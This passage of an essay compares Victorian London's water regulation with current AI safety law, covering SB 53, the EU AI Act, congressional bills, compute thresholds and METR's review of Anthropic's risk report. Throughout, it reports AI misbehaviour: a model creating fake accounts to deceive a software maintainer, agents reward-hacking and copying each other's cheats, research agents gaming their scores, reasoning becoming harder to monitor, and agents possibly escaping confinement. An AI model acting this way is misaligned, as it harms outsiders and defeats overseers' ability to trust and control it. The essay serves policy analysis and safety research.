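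The evidence that agents have a lasting goal of cheating is weaker. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 per cent cheated. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. Such a test might miss a hidden goal, but these results give no positive reason to believe one exists.

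Other researchers look for an explanation in the characters that appear in the training text. A model trained on many stories about cheats and rogue machines may, after cheating once, continue to act like a character who cheats. If so, the model's later behavior should depend on what an act means as well as on how it is rewarded. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (mbgsec, 2025) describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper that tested a similar idea. Models that learned to cheat in training also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Adding one line to the training instructions that described reward hacking as acceptable prevented much of this wider misbehavior.

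Anthropic's researchers think the models had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that the extra line broke this association. The blogger objects that a fix that depends on a prompt's wording is not a real fix. That is a fair concern about relying on it, but the result is still good evidence about the cause, because the line changed what cheating meant without removing the opportunity to cheat. Imitation could also explain why Vaid's agents followed their group, since people do the same and the models learned from human writing. Anthropic takes the idea seriously enough that its alignment team works on an ideal "persona" for Claude, according to the company's *Alignment* page.

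The least dramatic explanation is incoherence. The model may have no stable goal or character, and long, difficult tasks may just give it more chances to go wrong. Its failures should then vary between runs and follow no consistent purpose. Mythos 5 roughly fits this pattern, since it went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs and its answers about harm often contradicted its actions. But random error cannot explain why a single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent.

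These explanations are compatible. A model could learn to cheat from a flawed reward, extend the habit to other conduct through imitation, and show it in only some runs because of incoherence. No experiment described here cleanly distinguishes the explanations, partly because several predict the same result.

Newer models behaved better in repeats of the AISI test, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but one that depends on recognising the test might not. The same question applies to a report covered in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), which found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely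 to cheat on complex tasks.

### How far researchers can read a model's internals

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, might settle some of this. Its practitioners once hoped to explain whole networks part by part, but two leading teams have moved away from that aim. In December 2025, Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help within about 18 months, including tracing the root causes of bad behaviour.

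Lindsey also says this has become urgent because more of the models' problem-solving now happens without appearing in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has had some success with tools that translate the models' internal activity into text, and uses them in its working monitors, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

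Vaid also looked for evidence inside an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, by training a detector for the internal activity that accompanies a statement that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49 (margin of error 0.36 to 0.61), and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47). The difference points towards the permission explanation, but the margins of error overlap, and the model is far smaller than the ones in the study's main experiments.

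Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding whole networks. The usual view was that a single neuron, one of a network's basic units, often mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its main evidence for this. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements in design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in much larger models too.

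Replying in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs, though some of it probably does. Even if it does, investigators of the AISI incident who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to work out how millions of neurons together led to a fake account.

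### Remedies found by trial and error

Developers can try remedies before they establish the cause. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach other agents early. After an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat, 20 per cent of its teammates still cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent if the record had already marked it as accepted.

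Chen and colleagues took trial and error much further by giving the search to AI agents. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time, out of ten that included deception, reward hacking and flattery of the user. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests, using this formula for each:

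Gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The program combined the tests with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any test shows no improvement. This mattered because methods tuned to a single test did not carry over to others. The agents kept whatever raised the score without significantly harming general ability, and never had to show why the model had been deceptive.

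For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for wider testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

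Most of the models had only two to seven billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, though the team also got good results on two models with 32 and 72 billion. It also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training. Nobody has checked whether such gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage that causes much of the trouble according to the flawed-reward explanation.

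The agents also cheated sometimes. Monitors caught 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, and in most of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged model because it might score higher by chance. None of these cases became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The method also works only on failures that people have already recognised and can measure. The agents have no test to improve on for a new or very rare failure. Some failures may appear only during tasks that last for days, so each trial would take far longer than half an hour.

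## Binding AI rules written before the causes are agreed

The European Union and California already have binding safety rules for developers of the most capable AI models, although researchers do not yet agree on why models cheat or deceive. New York's rules start on 1 January 2027. These three laws mostly require developers to look for dangers, write down how they will deal with them and report serious incidents. All three decide which developers must comply partly by the amount of computation used to train a model. Three serious proposals are pending in the US Congress.

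### Europe, California and New York

| Law | Main safety duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents, keep the model secure | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Process rule |
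| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Process rule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Process rule |

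The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Most companies that offer one in the EU must document how they built it, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for respecting copyright. The copyright duty is partly a source rule because it limits which material a developer may use, but it protects authors and has nothing to do with safety.

Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act does not set a score that a model must reach or specify how much mitigation is enough. Someone has to work out what "adequate" means, as Bolton had to do for "effectually".

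Companies can voluntarily sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. They should go ahead with a model only if they judge these risks "acceptable", and they normally have to bring in outside evaluators. This comes close to a performance standard, except that each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

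Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The delays that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that London's Water Examiner never had.

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risk, reduce it, and decide whether to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. The law does not define "extensively". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several ways the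 law lists.

The developer must then follow its own framework, but no official has to approve it. The strength of the legal duty therefore depends largely on what the developer chooses to promise. In London, by contrast, the Board of Trade had to confirm the plumbing rules that the water companies drafted.

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, it has a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a complaint of this kind in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety laws, objected that Anthropic had supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

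SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest mistake about how dangerous a model is would therefore not usually break the law. This is sensible when nobody can measure the danger reliably, but it leaves the Attorney General little to enforce beyond the company's own procedures.

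SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" is the part of the law closest to the failures that researchers have observed. The definition includes a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer normally has 15 days to report the incident. Nobody has to know why the model did it, so the rule can be applied while the causes are still in dispute.

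But SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. When Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts during the AISI test, it deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic, and nobody was hurt. The law probably does not require an incident like that to be reported, although it is one of the most serious on record.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That was a performance standard without a number, much like "wholesome" water. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's.

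Published safety frameworks are thus becoming the main requirement these laws share, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus. The penalties differ far more than the duties do. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year could face a penalty of at most $1 million (0.01 per cent of revenue) for one violation in California, but up to $300 million (3 per cent) in the EU.

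### The proposals in Congress

The oldest of the three proposals, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have overridden for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it worse than nothing.

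On 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft appeared, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced its rules for frontier developers as a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* considers that fast for Congress on any subject. The bill's duties varied with the size of the developer and included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Progress then slowed. By mid-September, committees had cleared 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

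Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

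| Proposal | Main duty | Who would check | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Put advanced models through evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Process rule |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Process rule, enforced by a licence |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Performance standard, not yet written |

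The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before internal use and before release. This matters because a developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A court could then hold a developer responsible for such an action without first determining whether a flawed reward or something else caused it.

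The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to a model's development. A bound on inputs comes closest to a source rule for safety, although it would limit the quantity of inputs rather than their source. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Much would depend on how "meaningful" is interpreted, because a researcher who approves hundreds of AI-written changes a day oversees the work in some sense but may understand very little of it.

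None of the three has a start date, because none is law. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. The 1852 Act gave the companies that had to move their intakes about twice as long, but the Thames changed much more slowly than AI models do.

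The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the Trump administration already runs something like the MONITOR Act's system of approval before release, and that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### What a line at 10²⁶ operations covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For the stage in which a model learns to predict text, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

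operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold.

Later training can push a model over SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because the total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If the original run used 9 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning added 1.2 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁶ and the model would be a frontier model.

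Lawmakers had good reasons to choose computation, since a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and it is comparatively easy to check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's description of it as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But computation is a proxy for what a model can do, and Anthropic has recently shown that the two have become only loosely connected.

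On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure also covers reinforcement learning and other later training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out, so it is broadly comparable with the count in SB 53.

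Most of 2026's Claude models are therefore not frontier models under California law. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases one of them. If one of them deceived its developers in the way the law describes, that would not count as a critical safety incident.

Anthropic is probably still covered, because SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, even one model above the law's compute threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that Kaplan's statement concerns only "most" models, so Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more. If no Claude model had crossed the threshold and Anthropic was not training one that would, SB 53's duties for frontier developers would not apply to Anthropic, although it is one of the world's leading AI companies.

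Anthropic agrees that the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs is too high, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, so the proposal is not an obvious attempt to burden competitors.

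Lowering the computation threshold would help only for a while. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for about two years of progress. If they cut it to a sixth each year, the same change would make up for about 15 months. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

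The EU already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and its Act counts computation more broadly, including computation used to generate artificial training data. A Claude model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A model above the European threshold is only presumed to have the most advanced capabilities. A company can argue that its model lacks them, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. This makes the European rule much less likely to become outdated, though each designation requires officials to judge what a model can do.

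Developers have begun to discuss other measures, mainly for coordinating a slowdown in AI development. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and called loss an excellent research tool but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit.

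In Kaplan's figures, three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. Companies measure loss on different texts and ran the capability tests under different conditions, so small gaps mean little. Still, under a limit on loss, the three Sonnets would have counted as nearly the same model. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could bring new risks.

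Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model, tests of how well it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors, and would place independent evaluators inside the companies. This approach fits the danger better than a count of operations, but it requires much more trust in the tests.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an early indication of what outside examiners can find out. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on its models up to July. One part assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

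Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it already knew about was unlikely to do much harm. It thought a model was very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all its behaviour without anyone noticing. It also expected its safeguards to stop some of the remaining harm. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

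Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge how the company presented its evidence but could not check that evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

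Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. That reassurance is weak because it will no longer hold as the models improve. They found that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

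They also concluded, from examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In the section on weapons, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material, and it downgraded its earlier assessment.

The reviewers had difficulty partly because they lacked access and partly because the science is undeveloped. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly prove false. They do report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models to do well on those particular tests.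 On this view, an auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised but cannot yet certify that its model is safe. The METR review supports her argument, since the reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its proof inadequate.

Soon afterwards, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was improving access by giving six METR staff almost the same use of its internal tools as its own risk assessors have (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis but kept the right to remove confidential information.

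METR used this kind of access to examine a different danger, that AI systems could take over much of the work of building more powerful ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

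Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Even the people who saw all the evidence remained unsure what it meant, because much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations.

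## How far the water precedent carries over to AI

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the 1852 Act and rules for AI. Writers on AI who look to Victorian London usually choose John Snow, as an example of evidence leading to action. With the 1852 Act, Parliament acted first, ordering the companies to change their source and filter their water two years before Snow compared the customers of the two southern companies.

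Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, come closest to drawing this comparison. They want governments to treat online platforms as a public health problem, with posts as the water, websites as the pumps and unintended feedback between users and software as the risk of infection. They argue that a government first needs to be able to observe harm across a whole population, even if nobody can yet explain it. That fits London, where the registration of deaths began fifteen years before the 1852 Act. But they oversimplify the history when they write that miasma theory more often served to excuse inaction, since believers in bad air carried out London's largest sanitary programme of the 1840s. They are also mainly concerned with social media, not frontier models.

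*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) cites Snow and the smoking researcher Austin Bradford Hill to show that officials can act on a pattern before scientists find the mechanism. Smoking is the better example. Hill and Richard Doll found that smokers were 9 to 30 times as likely to get lung cancer, and governments acted decades before anyone worked out the molecular details. Snow had never seen the cholera bacterium, but he had already worked out that people swallowed the agent in water, which was most of what an engineer needed to know. When Parliament passed the 1852 law, it had no figures like Hill's and little faith in Snow's theory.

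Other writers have chosen different precedents. Black and Murray, in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, look for lessons in earlier industrial revolutions, while *The ‘Old AI’* looks at early electricity regulation. It warns that after a first serious AI accident, lawmakers may write rules for the company or use involved and miss the general cause. The 1852 Act was similarly narrow, covering the companies that had angered the public but not sewage or wells.

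### Testing without a causal theory

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that a safety test is useful only if a causal theory connects its result with what will happen later. Their main example is the car crash test, which relies on Newton's second law:

F = m × a

A car that hits something at a lower speed decelerates less sharply, so the force on it is smaller. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should therefore protect them at 30, and a regulator can use one crash to predict the results of many others. Nobody has a comparable physical law for predicting how a large language model will respond to one request from how it responded to another. Its developers do not choose which features of a request it responds to, and it may respond to an accidental one. Researchers found that some models answered "yes" to any question containing the words "Do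 you see a".

Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with six requests, three dangerous and three safe. The toy refuses all the dangerous ones and passes. But all three dangerous requests happened to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones did, so the toy may have learned only to refuse requests with that word. It could still answer a child who said "provide instructions for building a bomb".

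London's history supports part of this argument. Koch could use a count of harmless bacteria as a safety limit because he had good reason to think that sand filtered dangerous bacteria the same way. The chemists of 1866 had no such link between organic matter and cholera, and they found nothing wrong in their tests while people were dying. But the argument is about performance standards, and Parliament did not have to predict anything from a test to order the companies to stop taking water from the tidal Thames.

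Stanovsky and colleagues also go too far when they say that nobody can know whether a test of any size indicates future behaviour. A random sample can support a prediction without a causal theory. Suppose testers pick n conversations at random from real use and find no failures. They can work out the highest failure rate, p, that would still produce such a clean sample one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

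Testers who see no failures in 3,000 conversations can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This is much better than having no evidence, but it applies only to use that resembles the sample, so it is little help in predicting failures on a new kind of task or against a determined attacker. It is also a weak guarantee for a popular product, because a million conversations a day could still produce up to 1,000 failures.

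For high-risk uses, Stanovsky and colleagues suggest requiring a person to approve what the model does. For low-risk uses, they suggest having companies tell people which failures the companies cannot rule out. Requiring human approval is a process rule, so it avoids the problem with tests, but it works only if the person can tell when the model is wrong.

### Whether thin evidence is a reason to wait

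In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that preceded SB 53, and said regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. Companies disclose what suits them, and researchers study what is easy to measure. A run of successes can also mislead: the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch.

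Casper and colleagues divide regulation into "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do, and "process" rules, which govern how they do it. They argue that poor evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to hurry with process rules. They list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, most of which make developers document something, such as their risk assessments, their use of computing power or serious incidents. Without a legal duty to document these things, companies have a reason to keep quiet. The paper quotes a legal guide warning that an engineer's email about a possible fault may later help someone sue the company. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues counted nine of the fifteen measures fully in place in the EU. Britain and the United States each had only one, a government AI institute.

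The ban on tidal water was a substantive rule by their definition. It rested on thin evidence and probably saved many lives, which counts against postponing every such rule until the science is settled. But London also shows why their documentation duties matter. In 1852 Parliament ordered the companies to filter their water, but it did not create a Water Examiner until 1871, and the East London Company's breach went unnoticed in between.

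Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. The complaint is fair, but as with Letheby, a conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument and does not refute it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of strict rules. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay from April 2025, they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events and no precise model. They favour policies that reduce uncertainty, such as incident reporting. They also favour "resilience", which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They oppose requiring a licence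 to build AI models, partly because they think a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The 1852 Act would have failed that test if its supporters had justified it only by Snow's theory, but they did not need to rely on the theory because almost everyone found the river disgusting. Some AI rules could also win support on ordinary grounds, since people who disagree completely about the risk of extinction can agree that an AI agent should not break into a stranger's computer. Narayanan and Kapoor expected agents trained to pursue a single long-term goal to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The AISI incident of July 2026 does not fit that expectation well, although it did no reported harm.

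Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answered an earlier version of their argument about probability. He writes that governments already regulate climate change and pandemics without precise odds. For risks like these he recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, the government should regulate if doing nothing could end in catastrophe and regulation would at worst delay some useful products.

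Tokson also thinks experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. Someone would have to build an AI far more capable than people, its aims would have to conflict with theirs, and humanity would have to lose. This does not help much if the probabilities are guesses. If each could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, their product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 73 per cent.

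A government can apply maximin without that number, but it must know which policy has the worse worst case. In the 1840s, emptying London's cesspools put more sewage into the drinking water, though it had looked like the cautious choice. An AI rule based on a mistaken mechanism could backfire too. For example, when Google accidentally penalised models for discussing shortcuts in their written reasoning, the share of shortcuts they left unmentioned went up. A law that imposed the same penalty might seem prudent and have the same effect.

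### A remedy that works against several causes

The water companies could protect their customers without knowing what in the water was harmful. Moving an intake upriver kept out much of what London's sewage carried, and a good filter held back mud, worms and bacteria. Both were ordinary engineering by 1852. The Chelsea company had been filtering its water for 23 years, and the Lambeth company had just opened its new works upriver.

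Some remedies for AI work in the same way. An agent without an internet connection cannot attack a stranger's computer, whether a flawed reward, a goal of its own, an imitated character or confusion led it to try. If AISI had disconnected its July 2026 test from the internet, researchers would still have had a worrying transcript to study, but the model could not have created fake accounts on a real site. Operators can also limit an agent's access to passwords and how much it can spend, or require a person to approve irreversible actions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the best defences lie outside the AI system.

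These remedies make an agent less useful, whereas water from Thames Ditton could be used for everything that water from Battersea could. An agent without the internet or any passwords cannot do much of the work people buy it for, so operators will keep wanting exceptions. A capable agent may also find a way out. Cholera bacteria got through a filter only where the sand failed to stop them, but an agent that is good at finding faults in software might find one in the program that confines it.

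Remedies that change the model are more likely to depend on the cause of the failure. Fixing a grader may do little if the model learned to cheat from text it was trained on. Trial and error can still reduce a known failure, as Chen and colleagues showed, but developers who do not know why a method works have less reason to expect it to keep working after further training.

In one respect, AI rules about confinement may be better founded than the 1852 Act was. Parliament had no proof that filters saved lives, whereas an engineer can check directly whether a machine is disconnected. If it is, an agent on that machine cannot reach the internet.

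### Counting the harm

Snow and Simon could measure the effect of the water because the General Register Office, which did not answer to the water companies, counted deaths. A death was hard to hide, and the census gave the number of people at risk. But the official figures left out the source of the victims' water until 1853.

AI has no comparable office. The best-known public record, the AI Incident Database, collects cases from news reports and voluntary submissions, so it depends on what journalists choose to cover. The EU and California require developers to report certain serious incidents but rely on the developers to notice and classify them. A count of incidents also does not give a rate without the number of tasks performed. Ten break-ins in a thousand tasks would be much more alarming than ten in a billion.

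In other ways AI is easier to monitor than cholera was. Companies that run agents on their own computers can log almost everything the agents do, which is how Anthropic could search about 481 million transcripts. Tempest-Walters proposes making such logs comparable across organisations. A language model would summarise each exchange between a professional and an AI system in eight fields, including the task, the AI's recommendation and its reasons, how well these agree with policy and evidence, and whether the professional overruled the recommendation. In medicine, similarly, researchers could not reliably link cholesterol to heart disease until an American programme standardised the measurements of more than 500 laboratories.

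In a small trial, Tempest-Walters had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score 57 treatment plans for 19 fictional patients. A panel of specialists and two older OpenAI models had each written one plan per patient. Gemini scored each plan twice. Its two scores for agreement with policy matched in 84 per cent of cases, and its two scores for evidence matched in 81 per cent.

The scores for the severity of a possible mistake matched in 88 per cent of cases, but two runs would have agreed most of the time by chance, because Gemini put 52 of the 57 plans in the highest category. The trial shows that the scorer was fairly consistent. Tempest-Walters leaves testing whether low scores predict harm to future work.

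Tempest-Walters also identifies the main difference from epidemiology, that the measuring instrument is the same kind of system as the thing it measures. The clerks who registered cholera deaths did not share the faults of the filter beds, but two language models trained on similar text may share a blind spot, so one checking the other could approve mistakes it would have made itself. Using a model from a different company, as Tempest-Walters did, reduces this problem but does not remove it. The problem was worse in Anthropic's search because a Claude model reviewed the transcripts of other Claude models.

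An independent office could count AI incidents without solving all of these problems. The gap in the figures before 1853 suggests that, from the start, it should record the model's version, tools and permissions, and how many similar tasks ended without an incident. An investigator would need those details to test any explanation later.

### Comparing like with like

In south London, neighbours on the same street drank water from different companies for reasons unrelated to their health. AI researchers can often make a fairer comparison. Vaid gave records to copies of the same model, varying only whether the records marked a cheat as accepted. Lubin and Gilbert want platforms to run randomised trials routinely during product development and to measure the effect on users' mental health as well as on growth. An AI company could similarly give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its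 customers.

However, such a trial would miss harm to people who aren't customers. Most people who fell ill from Southwark and Vauxhall's water had drunk it, but the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted was not its user. If one company's agents attacked more outsiders than another's, the two companies' customers might still look equally well off. Snow faced a milder version of this problem once cholera began to spread from person to person and reached more of Lambeth's customers.

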